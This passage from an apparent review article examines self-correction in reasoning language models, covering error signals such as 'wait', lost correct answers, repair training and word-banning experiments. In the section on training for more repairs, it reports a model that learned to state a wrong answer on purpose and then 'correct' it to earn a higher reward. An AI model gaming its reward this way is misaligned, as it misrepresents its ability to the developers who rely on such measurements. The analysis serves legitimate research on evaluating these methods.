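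The researchers' statistical analyses gave different results on whether uncertainty predicts success on the second pass. In the 464,000 pairs, uncertainty had no clear relationship with success after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. In a smaller test with 500 pairs for each of three other cues, all of which suggested that the first attempt was wrong, greater uncertainty was associated with much higher odds of success.

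Uncertainty can still help developers choose which answers to review, since they can measure it without knowing the right answer. It would direct the second pass toward answers likely to be wrong and away from those likely to be right. The evidence that a model reviews better when it is uncertain is much weaker.

### Reviewing work that has no single right answer

Most of these tests use questions with one correct answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models the more open task of writing new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

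Each model had to produce four questions at a time, either by inventing them or by finding existing trick questions not already in the test. Three language models judged each question, and it failed if any judge found that it broke a rule. The models then reflected on their failed questions and tried again.

The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, a repair rate of about 27% among the questions that had failed. Only failed questions were sent back, so no valid question could become invalid, as in the early studies that used an answer key. Models that tried again without a written reflection did about as well as those that used keywords or step-by-step instructions from their reflections. A written explanation of the failure helped somewhat more.

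When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first attempt 85.4% of the time. Random matching would give 74.7% because a few kinds of failure were so common, so the models repeated their mistakes about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads, incorrectly wrote that it wasn't part of the test, and submitted it again on the second attempt.

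Weatherhead and colleagues report that reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models, with an average improvement of 3.6 points against 11.1. Their results for individual models don't support this, since the five reasoning models and the three others both gained an average of 21.6 points. The reported averages are also both too low to be consistent with the overall gain of 21.1 points. It is safer to conclude that reasoning models had no advantage on this task.

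The judges agreed only moderately with human graders (kappa = 0.54), which adds some uncertainty to the results. When they rejected a valid question, the model got another chance to pass, but nobody rechecked the bad questions they accepted. These errors can make reflection look more useful than it is.

### A reasoning model that keeps its answers

Newer models may have the opposite problem from GPT-3.5 and change too few answers. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model for images and text. Adding "Wait" to its responses corrected 0.3% of answers and made 0.2% incorrect, moving accuracy from 79.8% to 79.9%. Adding "Alternatively" corrected none and made 0.3% incorrect.

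If those are shares of all answers, the model changed only about one in 400 of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about one in 70 of its wrong ones, so review made little difference either way. The model is small, at 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find more of its own mistakes.

### Training for more repairs

When a model almost never changes its answers, reinforcement learning has few corrections to reward, so researchers have looked for ways to create more. Qian, Su and colleagues (*SVSR*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a conventional model that also handles images, to check and correct its work within a single response. They first trained it to imitate 5,000 examples that GPT-4o had helped to write. The model then produced several solutions to each problem, and a stronger model picked out better and worse ones for it to learn from.

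| Stage | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.15% | 1.22% | 48.18% |
| After imitation | 16.81% | 5.31% | 61.92% |
| After learning from ranked solutions | 23.10% | 2.89% | 69.15% |

Imitation increased repairs but more than quadrupled losses. The later training added more repairs and reduced losses by almost half, though losses were still more than twice as common as before training. Qian and colleagues don't clearly state which problems they used for these measurements, or whether the first two columns are shares of all answers or only of those that started wrong or right.

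If the figures are shares of all answers, review added 8.9 points to accuracy before training and 20.2 afterward. If they are repair and loss rates, the benefit depends on how accurate the model's first answers are. Review would then help the original model as long as fewer than 89% of its first answers were right. That limit would drop to 76% after imitation and return to 89% after the final training.

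Rewarding repairs directly can train a model to make mistakes so that it can correct them. Ding and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, 0.75 for being right both times, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, their model began to reason correctly but state a wrong answer, then make a trivial correction to get the higher reward. Counting repairs would therefore overstate this model's ability to find its mistakes.

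SCoRe's formula appears to create a similar incentive. Two right answers earn a total of 2 in rewards and bonus, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns more whenever α is above 1, which is the range Kumar and colleagues recommend. But their model's first answers became more accurate during training, so it doesn't seem to have exploited this incentive.

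Ding and colleagues avoided the problem by separating the two skills. They collected eight responses per problem, each with a first and a second solution, and recombined the halves into 64 pairs. This produced many examples of a wrong solution followed by a right one, even if the model had never made that repair itself. At first they trained only the second half of each pair, so the model gained nothing by making a deliberate mistake in the first half. Later they trained the first half too, but only when both solutions were right or both were wrong.

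The resulting model averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Without the recombined pairs, the average was 67.4%. Pairing the halves at random raised it only to 68.6%, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

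## What happens in a trace when a correct answer is lost?

A model may lose a correct answer by doubting a sound result because it conflicts with a quick guess, making a new mistake while solving the problem again, running out of tokens while checking, or working out one answer and writing down another. Nobody has reliably measured how common each of these is. Zhou and colleagues came closest when they read 80 such cases, but their analysis has the errors described earlier.

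### An early guess competes with the worked answer

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter r in "strawberry". The model spelled out the word and found three. It then wrote that it thought strawberry had two, counted again, and found three again. At one point it suggested that the word might have only one r after the e, which would have made two the correct count. After several more counts it answered three, so this trace narrowly kept its correct answer.

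Dang and colleagues propose that a model has a rough guess before it starts reasoning, and that it reflects more when its worked answer disagrees with the guess. To measure the guess, they made the model answer without reasoning, 64 times per question, and calculated how far these direct answers were from the answer it gave after reasoning. They tested R1, QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on letter counting, logic questions and AIME problems. In their main results, traces in the half with the larger distances were 21% to 43% longer.

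Harder questions could produce the same pattern by leading to both worse guesses and longer traces. The researchers found evidence against this explanation: models took about as long to reach a first answer whether the guess was near or far. On AIME problems, though, the distance also depends on the size of the answer. A guess of 20 is much further from 900 than from 30, even if the model is equally unsure of both.

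Two further experiments tested cause and effect in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer, then let it continue. The model wrote 31% to 53% less after that point. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting but rose on the harder tasks, with correct answers on the 2025 AIME increasing from 11 to 14 out of 30. However, deleting the question removes both the guess and the information the model would need for a proper check, so the shorter traces don't prove that the guess had been causing the doubt.

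The other experiment changed the guess itself. The researchers trained the model on 50 rewordings of a false answer to each of 500 letter-counting questions on which its guesses had been close to its final answers. Its traces grew from 356 to 455 tokens and its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%, compared with a model trained on false answers to other questions. Training on correct answers to the questions with the worst guesses instead shortened traces from 601 to 412 tokens.

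This is good evidence that a wrong guess can cause extra reflection, at least in letter counting. It is weaker evidence about lost correct answers, because Dang and colleagues measured length and overall accuracy, not changes from right to wrong. Some of the six-point drop may come from cases where the model counted correctly and then switched to the planted answer, but the model could also have miscounted from the start.

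### Mistakes build on one another in later solutions

A model that has the right answer may solve the problem again and make a mistake the second time. Jiang and colleagues argue that such mistakes lead to more mistakes, and they represent these chains of errors as trees. Suppose a model working on the school-trip problem adds 48 and 27 to get 65. It then gets a total of 81 pupils instead of 91 and concludes that two 45-seat coaches are enough, when three are needed. The faulty sum is the root of the tree, the wrong total branches from it, and the wrong number of coaches branches from the total. An unrelated mistake would start a new tree.

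To build the trees, the researchers had a language model find the errors in each trace. For every error, a model then rated how likely each earlier error was to have caused it, starting with the nearest. The first earlier error to reach a set score became the parent. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Problem set | Trees, first solution | Trees, later solutions | Errors per tree, first | Errors per tree, later |
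|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| MATH-500 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

On the AIME, the trees were also deeper in later solutions, at 5.7 levels against 4.9 in earlier ones. Correcting a root error by hand made new errors appear more slowly. Correcting only the errors that stemmed from it didn't help much, because the root kept producing more.

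Multiplying trees by errors per tree gives roughly 22 errors in a first solution to a MATH-500 problem and 43 in a later one. Yet Qwen3-8B answered 95.9% of these problems correctly in the same study, so most of the supposed errors must have been harmless, been fixed, or not been errors. The comparison between first and later solutions also doesn't adjust for their length or separate traces that lost a correct answer from the rest.

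A related experiment suggests why an error might survive. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made a mistake early in the trace. The model corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time during its first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later ones. In those later solutions, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake in 64.2% of cases, and made no correction in 31.1%. Distance could explain some of this drop, since an early mistake is much further back by the time the model reaches a later solution. The researchers link these results to lost answers through their solution-level counts, which have the problems described earlier.

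### Checking until the tokens run out

Sometimes the model hits the token limit while rechecking a correct answer, without ever writing a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* describes a trace from a small Nvidia Nemotron model on a 2025 AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model correctly calculated 2304 − 2025 = 279, then checked the answer by working through the problem again and got the same result. It then tried another approach, wrote that the answer might be 279 but needed verifying, and ran out of tokens.

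In a second trace, the model reached the correct answer of 237 twice and also ran out of tokens while checking its work. The paper presents both traces as examples of drift away from a correct answer, but the excerpts contain no wrong candidate answer. A higher token limit might have saved these answers, though it wouldn't help a model that has already rejected the right one.

Endless repetition has the same effect. Dang and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got stuck repeating itself in 6.6% of letter-counting traces when its latest number was far from its guesses, compared with 2.8% when the two were close. Deleting the question raised accuracy, and they attribute most of the gain to traces that would otherwise have got stuck.

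### The model works out one answer and writes another

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a stranger failure called "answer thrashing". In its example, the model is finding the area S of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It identifies the mistake and works out 24 again, but still gives 48 as its final answer. The model writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later attributes the error to a demon. In its closing explanation, it multiplies both sides by −2, gets 24, and then states that the area is 48.

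The cause was probably a mistake in the training data. The correct answer is 24, but the problem was labeled 48, so attempts that ended in 48 received a higher reward whatever their working showed. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that a feature that promotes writing "48" was already active during the problem statement. The model had apparently memorized the wrong answer. As in Dang and colleagues' account, an answer tied to the question itself competed with the answer from the working, but here the model gave the wrong one.

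Automatic flip counts can also be wrong when the answer label is wrong. In this example, a program using the faulty label would grade 24 as wrong and 48 as right, so it would count the change as an incorrect-to-correct flip.

Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on training problems with wrong labels. It did not see such distressed behavior in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports thrashing in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. In one example, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts even though it had worked out that the answer was 405 or 810. Mythos Preview usually recovered, so most of these episodes would not end with the correct answer lost.

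### How the chance of success moves along a trace

A written answer doesn't show how likely the model was to keep it. The pass rates described earlier are a better indication. Wolf and colleagues measured them on the 2025 AIME for R1-Distill models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

In traces that ended correctly, the pass rate usually climbed toward 100% in several steps, with occasional reversals, while in traces that ended wrong it stayed low and fluctuated. This suggests that in most of these failures the model never reliably produced the correct answer. It may have written the right answer at some point, but it would often have given a different one if it had stopped there.

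Even successful traces had some drops from one "Wait" to the next. The researchers plotted the changes as ratios on a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 2% to 1% looks as large as a fall from 80% to 40%. With 100 samples, the fall from 2% to 1% is a difference of one answer, so some of the apparent drops may be noise.

In another experiment, they had the model give an answer, reopened its thinking with "Wait" for up to 100 or 1,000 tokens, and repeated the process. Some traces went from no correct answers in 20 samples to nearly all correct within a few rounds. Others stayed the same or got worse. The longer rounds gave the model room to do new work on the problem, so the gains may not come from checking the old answer.

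Larger models seem better at abandoning rejected ideas. With ordinary random sampling, the share of failed traces that returned to a step already marked as wrong fell from 48% for the smallest model to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Hard problems cause both reflection and error

Traces with a lot of reconsideration may be wrong more often simply because hard problems prompt more of it, just as they prompt longer traces. If a model wrote 1,000 traces on easy problems and 1,000 on hard ones, and changing course had no effect on accuracy in either set, the traces with more reconsideration would still be wrong more often overall, because more of them would come from hard problems.

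| Problems | Traces that change course | Right among these | Other traces | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 (80%) | 990 | 792 (80%) |
| Hard | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Total | 110 | 18 (16%) | 1,890 | 882 (47%) |

Changing course made no difference on any problem. It looks very harmful in the totals only because most of the changes happened on hard problems.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report a gap of this kind. They had GPT-4o label traces in which a model abandoned one strategy for another partway through, which they call a reasoning shift. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces across all their models and tasks. Their best-known accuracy figures come from Qwen2.5-1.5B alone, which shifted in 7.6% of its traces. It was right in 2.57% of the traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without.

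The total includes 320,000 attempts at Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. These attempts account for about 83% of the traces with shifts. The last row of the table gives the result without Rush Hour.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
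| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |
| Without Rush Hour | 2.4% | 15.0% | 27.9% |

Traces without a shift look more than six times as accurate as those with one when the puzzles are included, but less than twice as accurate when they are excluded. The gap in percentage points barely changes, from 13.9 with the puzzles to 12.9 without them. The combined figure also doesn't show that traces with shifts were right more often on the crosswords.

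d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then compared traces on the same problem, with a further adjustment for sampling temperature. The gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. On crosswords, the apparent benefit shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, which could easily be chance. So more than half of the mathematics gap reflected the circumstances in which shifts occurred, but a substantial part remained.

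Those 8.3 points don't measure how often the model loses a correct answer, because the comparison doesn't show whether it had one before it changed strategy. The model may have changed strategy because its first attempt was already going badly, in which case the change resulted from the failure and might even have been the best chance of recovery.

### Warning signs in the text

*Know When to Stop* looks for six signs of trouble that a simple program can detect: repeated phrases, hedging such as "wait" and "not sure", changes of approach, remarks about contradictions, numbers that recur in calculations, and unusual length. It checks for these in 960 Nemotron traces on the 2024 AIME, sorted into five groups by length.

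Hedging was about equally frequent in right and wrong traces, at around 0.5 expressions per 100 words. The frequency of recurring numbers differed much more. Among the shortest traces, wrong ones had 14.6 per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. Wrong traces also had more in every other length group except the longest. The researchers take this as a sign that in failing traces the model keeps recalculating results it already has.

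The measurement doesn't fully support that interpretation. The program flags a number that appears at least three times near symbols such as plus and equals signs, but a model can reuse a number without recalculating it. Sorting by length also doesn't control for differences between problems. A problem that involves listing many cases will produce more recurring numbers, and it may also be harder. Finally, the comparison is between right and wrong traces, so it doesn't distinguish a correct answer that the model lost from one it never found.

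The paper also tests DASH, a method for training models to keep correct answers. DASH divides a trace at its candidate answers, then rewards the text that leads to a correct candidate and penalizes the text that leads to a wrong one, instead of giving the whole trace a single score.

DASH raised Nemotron's average accuracy on four mathematics sets from 57.0% to 57.5% when added to one existing training method, and from 58.1% to 59.5% when added to a second. With the second method, the model also changed approach less often, 1.07 times per trace instead of 1.80. But on the 2025 AIME, where the researchers report the most drift from right to wrong, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with one method and fell by 2.8 with the other. If DASH worked mainly by preventing the loss of correct answers, the gains should have been clearest there.

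### More review, lower accuracy on the same question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) control for difficulty more directly in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. A language model labeled each passage as progress or review, where review means checking, restating or undoing earlier work. The researchers then compared each trace's share of review with the average for the same model and question, so a hard question couldn't create a difference just by prompting more review.

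For most models, traces with more review were correct less often. The pattern was clearest on harder mathematics problems and weaker on the science questions. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose mathematics traces were correct more often when they contained more review. The other models were sampled at four temperatures, but Claude could be sampled at only one. If temperature affected both review and accuracy, it could explain some of the correlation in the other models.

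A better predictor of correctness was the share of a trace's steps that belonged to abandoned lines of reasoning. Traces with a smaller share were right more often for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Feng and colleagues also sampled 64 attempts per problem and picked the one with the smallest share, which raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5% to 13%. This shows that the measure is useful for picking answers. They describe it as causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change what happened in any of them.

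Their editing experiment tested this more directly. They took 240 mathematics traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one just after an abandoned line of reasoning, and had the model continue from that point eight times. They then repeated this with the abandoned reasoning removed, and again with a short summary in its place.

| Model and part removed | Abandoned part kept | Removed | Replaced by a summary |
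|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned part | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned part | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first abandoned part | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last abandoned part | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the abandoned part raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to influence a model after the model abandons it. Summaries of the failed attempt kept most of the benefit in three of the four comparisons, which suggests that the full text usually does more harm than a summary.

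However, the researchers used only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Removing any passage from such a trace takes away some of the text that led to that answer, so it could raise accuracy even if the passage wasn't a failed attempt. To rule this out, they would need to remove equally long passages of ordinary progress from the same traces and check whether accuracy rose less.

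## Does "wait" mean that the model has found an error?

A model is more likely to have just made a mistake when it writes "wait", but usually it hasn't. In the most direct test so far, a model was about three times as likely to write the word after a planted error as after correct work. But models take many more correct steps than wrong ones, so most uses of "wait" still follow correct work.

### Planting an error

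Kou and colleagues ran this test on OLMo-3 RL-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the OLMo-3 base model. For each problem, they took some correct opening steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. In the school-trip problem, one version might contain "48 + 27 = 75" and the other "48 + 27 = 65". The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. The two versions differ only in the error, so problem difficulty can't explain why "wait" follows one more often than the other.

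The hit rate is the share of versions with an error after which the model writes "wait". The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free versions after which it writes the word anyway. Both are needed, because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a perfect hit rate and detect nothing. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two rates into two other measures:

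sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is 0 if the word is equally common after errors and after correct steps, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion measures the model's general tendency to write the word, and lower values mean a stronger tendency.

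After reinforcement learning, the hit rate was 73.7% (z = 0.63) and the false-alarm rate was 25.4% (z = −0.66). The difference between the z-scores gives a sensitivity of 1.29.

| "Wait" in OLMo-3 RL-Zero | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The model wrote "wait" more readily, and the word also became a better indicator of errors. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.77 while the criterion fell to 0.01, the hit rate would have been about 65% and the false-alarm rate about 35%. The actual hit rate was higher and the actual false-alarm rate was lower. This result contradicts the prediction Kou and colleagues made before the experiment, that reinforcement learning would weaken the link between the word and errors.

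The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of training. When all revision markers are counted, not just "wait", sensitivity in RL-Zero rose from 0.57 to 1.09. In two other OLMo-3 models, which had already learned from reasoning traces, reinforcement learning changed sensitivity much less, from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger one. A "wait" can therefore be stronger evidence of an error in one model than in another.

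### Why most alarms are false

To find out how often a "wait" follows a real error, we also need to know how common errors are. Suppose that 5% of steps contain one. This is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measurement. With the rates after training, 1,000 steps would look like this:

| | "Wait" follows | No "wait" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with an error | 37 | 13 | 50 |
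| Correct step | 241 | 709 | 950 |
| Total | 278 | 722 | 1,000 |

Only 37 of the 278 "waits" follow an error, or about 13%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

chance of an error after "wait" = (error rate × hit rate) / (error rate × hit rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate)

A "wait" is still evidence of an error. A step that isn't followed by the word has a 13 in 722 (1.8%) chance of containing an error, and a step that is followed by it is about seven times as likely to be wrong.

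The 13% depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of steps are wrong. If 1% were wrong, about 3% of "waits" would follow an error, and if 20% were wrong, about 42% would. A "wait" is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake on a problem that the model finds hard. With 5% of steps wrong, reinforcement learning would raise the share of "waits" that follow an error only from 11% to 13%. This is a smaller change than the hit rates suggest, because false alarms also became more common.

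This helps explain how a model can detect errors even though most of its rechecks find nothing. Long and colleagues found that only 5% to 15% of rechecks of earlier results corrected anything. If errors are rare, the rate could be that low even for a model that is good at detecting them, so it doesn't show that "wait" is just a habit.

But some uses of "wait" look like habit. Kou and colleagues compared solutions to one MATH-500 problem from before and after reinforcement learning. Both solutions were correct and fairly similar in length, but "wait" appeared 10 times in the earlier one and 36 times in the later one. The earlier model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the later one wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

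The hit rate may also be lower for errors that a model makes itself. A planted error may stand out because the model might never have written it, whereas the model's own errors were plausible enough for it to write. If "wait" followed only 40% of the model's own errors and nothing else changed, the 13% would fall to about 8%.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied how four conventional models respond to their own errors. After each step of a mathematics problem, the models had to state how confident they were that everything so far was correct. At the first mistake, their average confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. In every model, confidence dropped by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of mistakes. These models had no long reasoning training, and a model might notice a mistake without lowering the percentage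 it writes. Still, the results show that success with planted errors can't be assumed to carry over to real ones.

### Putting the word in

The planted-error test measures when a model writes "wait", but not whether the word affects what comes next. Researchers have to add the word themselves to measure that effect.

Kou and colleagues cut traces off after a correct step that the model had not gone on to revise, then inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next,". They checked whether the model restated the last quantity with a different value. In OLMo-3 RL-Zero after training, "Wait," led to a changed value no more often than "Next," (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0).

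Taken at face value, this would mean that the word alone doesn't push the model off a correct value. But the rule for spotting changed values was the unreliable one described earlier, and Kou and colleagues themselves call the result uninformative. The language model they used as a judge found a much larger effect:

| Inserted after a correct step | Judged revisions before reinforcement learning | After |
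|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

If these labels are roughly right, "Wait," prompts reconsideration, and "Hold on," works just as well. The judge also labeled fewer than 1% of the revisions after "Wait," as changing a right value to a wrong one, which would make the extra reconsideration mostly harmless. However, the size of the effect is unknown, because this judge missed most of the revisions that human experts found, and a second judge put the gap between "Wait," and "Next," at 6.2 points instead of 15.3.

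The word has a much clearer effect when it comes after an error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 conventional models the same wrong work in two forms, once in the user's message and once as the beginning of the model's own answer. Told by a user that 1 + 1 = 3, a model would correct the mistake. When the same statement appeared in its own answer, it often just stopped there. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

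blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer / success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for users' errors. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without "Wait" and 86.8% with it. With reasoning mode on, it reached the right answer in 84.3% of cases. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait".

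So adding "Wait" was often enough to get these models to fix an error that they would otherwise have left alone. But every answer in this experiment contained an error, so adding the word couldn't make a correct answer wrong, just as review couldn't in the early studies that used an answer key. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model should write "Wait" more often.

Theron tested doubt on both wrong and correct work. For the wrong work, it took problems that a model solved only some of the time and cut the failed attempts just after the first mistake. It then set the confidence rating at that point to 95% or 10%. A third version kept the model's own rating and added "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error", with the actual step number in place of 4. For the correct work, Theron compared only the 95% and 10% ratings.

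| Model | Wrong work, 95% rating | Wrong work, 10% rating | Wrong work, "Wait, I think…" | Correct work, 95% rating | Correct work, 10% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The table gives the share of continuations that ended with the right answer. In all four models, a low rating after a mistake led to more right answers, and the explicit sentence led to even more. The low rating also made every model do worse when its earlier work was correct. When Theron told the models to re-examine their steps if the rating was below 50%, the share of Llama's continuations from correct work that ended with the right answer was 76.2% with the high rating and 53.4% with the low one.

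These results are compatible with Kou and colleagues' finding of no difference between "Wait," and "Next,", because the experiments tested different things. Kou and colleagues added a single word after correct work and looked for an immediate change in one value. Theron mostly added doubt after a mistake and graded the final answer. Theron's added text also gave the model much more information. The instructions defined the rating as confidence in all the steps so far, and the sentence beginning with "Wait" stated that there was an error and where it was, so the effect can't be credited to the word "wait". The models differ too, since OLMo-3 RL-Zero already rechecks its work unprompted and Theron's models mostly don't.

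Theron's figures make it possible to calculate how accurate an alarm has to be before adding doubt is worthwhile. For Llama, the low rating gained 10.2 points after mistakes and cost 13.0 points after correct work. It therefore helps only if mistakes make up more than this share of the flagged steps:

13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%

For the other three models, the threshold ranges from 36% to 67%. An alarm that was right 13% of the time, like "wait" in the example above, would do more harm than good in all four models. OLMo-3's own "waits" aren't necessarily harmful, though, because a false alarm does little harm if the recheck that follows confirms the correct result, as most unprompted rechecks do.

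### "Wait" before and after the answer becomes likely

Models mostly get the word "wait" from training data. In Tsui's count, a typical example in ordinary fine-tuning collections contained no revision markers, while the typical examples in two large collections of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170. A model could therefore learn to write "wait" without learning when a check is useful.

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by comparing two models with the same base. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, a later version of Muennighoff and colleagues' model, was trained on about 1,000. They cut each trace at many points, asked for the answer, and calculated the probability the model gave the correct answer. For an answer of 91, this is the probability of writing 9 first multiplied by the probability of then writing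 1.

The probability often rose suddenly. Hwang and colleagues located the largest rise in each trace by comparing the average of the four measurements before each point with the average of the four after it. They sorted every "wait" by whether it came before or after this rise. The earlier ones tended to extend or redirect the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while the later ones tended to introduce another check of an answer the model had already reached.

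Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "waits" as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's were about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the right answer. After the jump, both models used the word about equally often. These results fit the idea that a small set of examples can teach a model the word but not when to use it.

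This doesn't prove that a "wait" causes the jump. Every trace has a largest rise somewhere, and the researchers labeled the words only after finding it. A model that is better at mathematics will also make more progress after any sentence, whether it begins with "Wait" or "So". Hwang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

They also found that "Wait" was more likely in traces that ended in a wrong answer. At the start of a new paragraph, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the word an average probability of 25.8% in those traces and 15.4% in traces that ended in the right answer. Problem difficulty could again explain the gap. But a "wait" after the jump comes when the model already favors the right answer, so a correct-to-incorrect flip could begin there.

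### Banning the words

If "wait" were necessary for checking, a model that couldn't write it should do much worse. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". They did this by lowering the scores a model uses to choose each next token, so that it would almost never choose the banned words.

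| Model | Problem set | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

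The traces became shorter, while accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. For QwQ and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the differences were one to five attempts out of 150, which could easily be chance. Both models improved by more than four points on the easier AMC problems.

The models kept checking their work without the banned words. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a false solution to an equation and then substituted the remaining one into both original equations. In its normal trace for the same problem, it repeatedly introduced new checks and derived essentially the same algebra five times. So a check doesn't require these words, and some of the checks they introduce add nothing.

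The ban hurt other models more. Kimi-VL, a reasoning model for images and text, lost 7.3 points on one set of visual problems as its traces became 60% shorter. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned from other models' traces, lost more than 12 points on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on the banned words because they learned to reason by imitating text that contained them. But these three models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 model that did well under the ban has 32 billion, so size could be the reason instead.

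Hwang and colleagues stopped each model from starting paragraphs of reasoning in its usual ways by banning the five words most associated with its wrong answers, but the results don't settle the question. Average accuracy on three test sets fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1-32B, although both had learned from R1's traces. QwQ's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, but its banned words didn't include "wait". They did include "the", "in" and "if", which a model needs for much more than expressing doubt.

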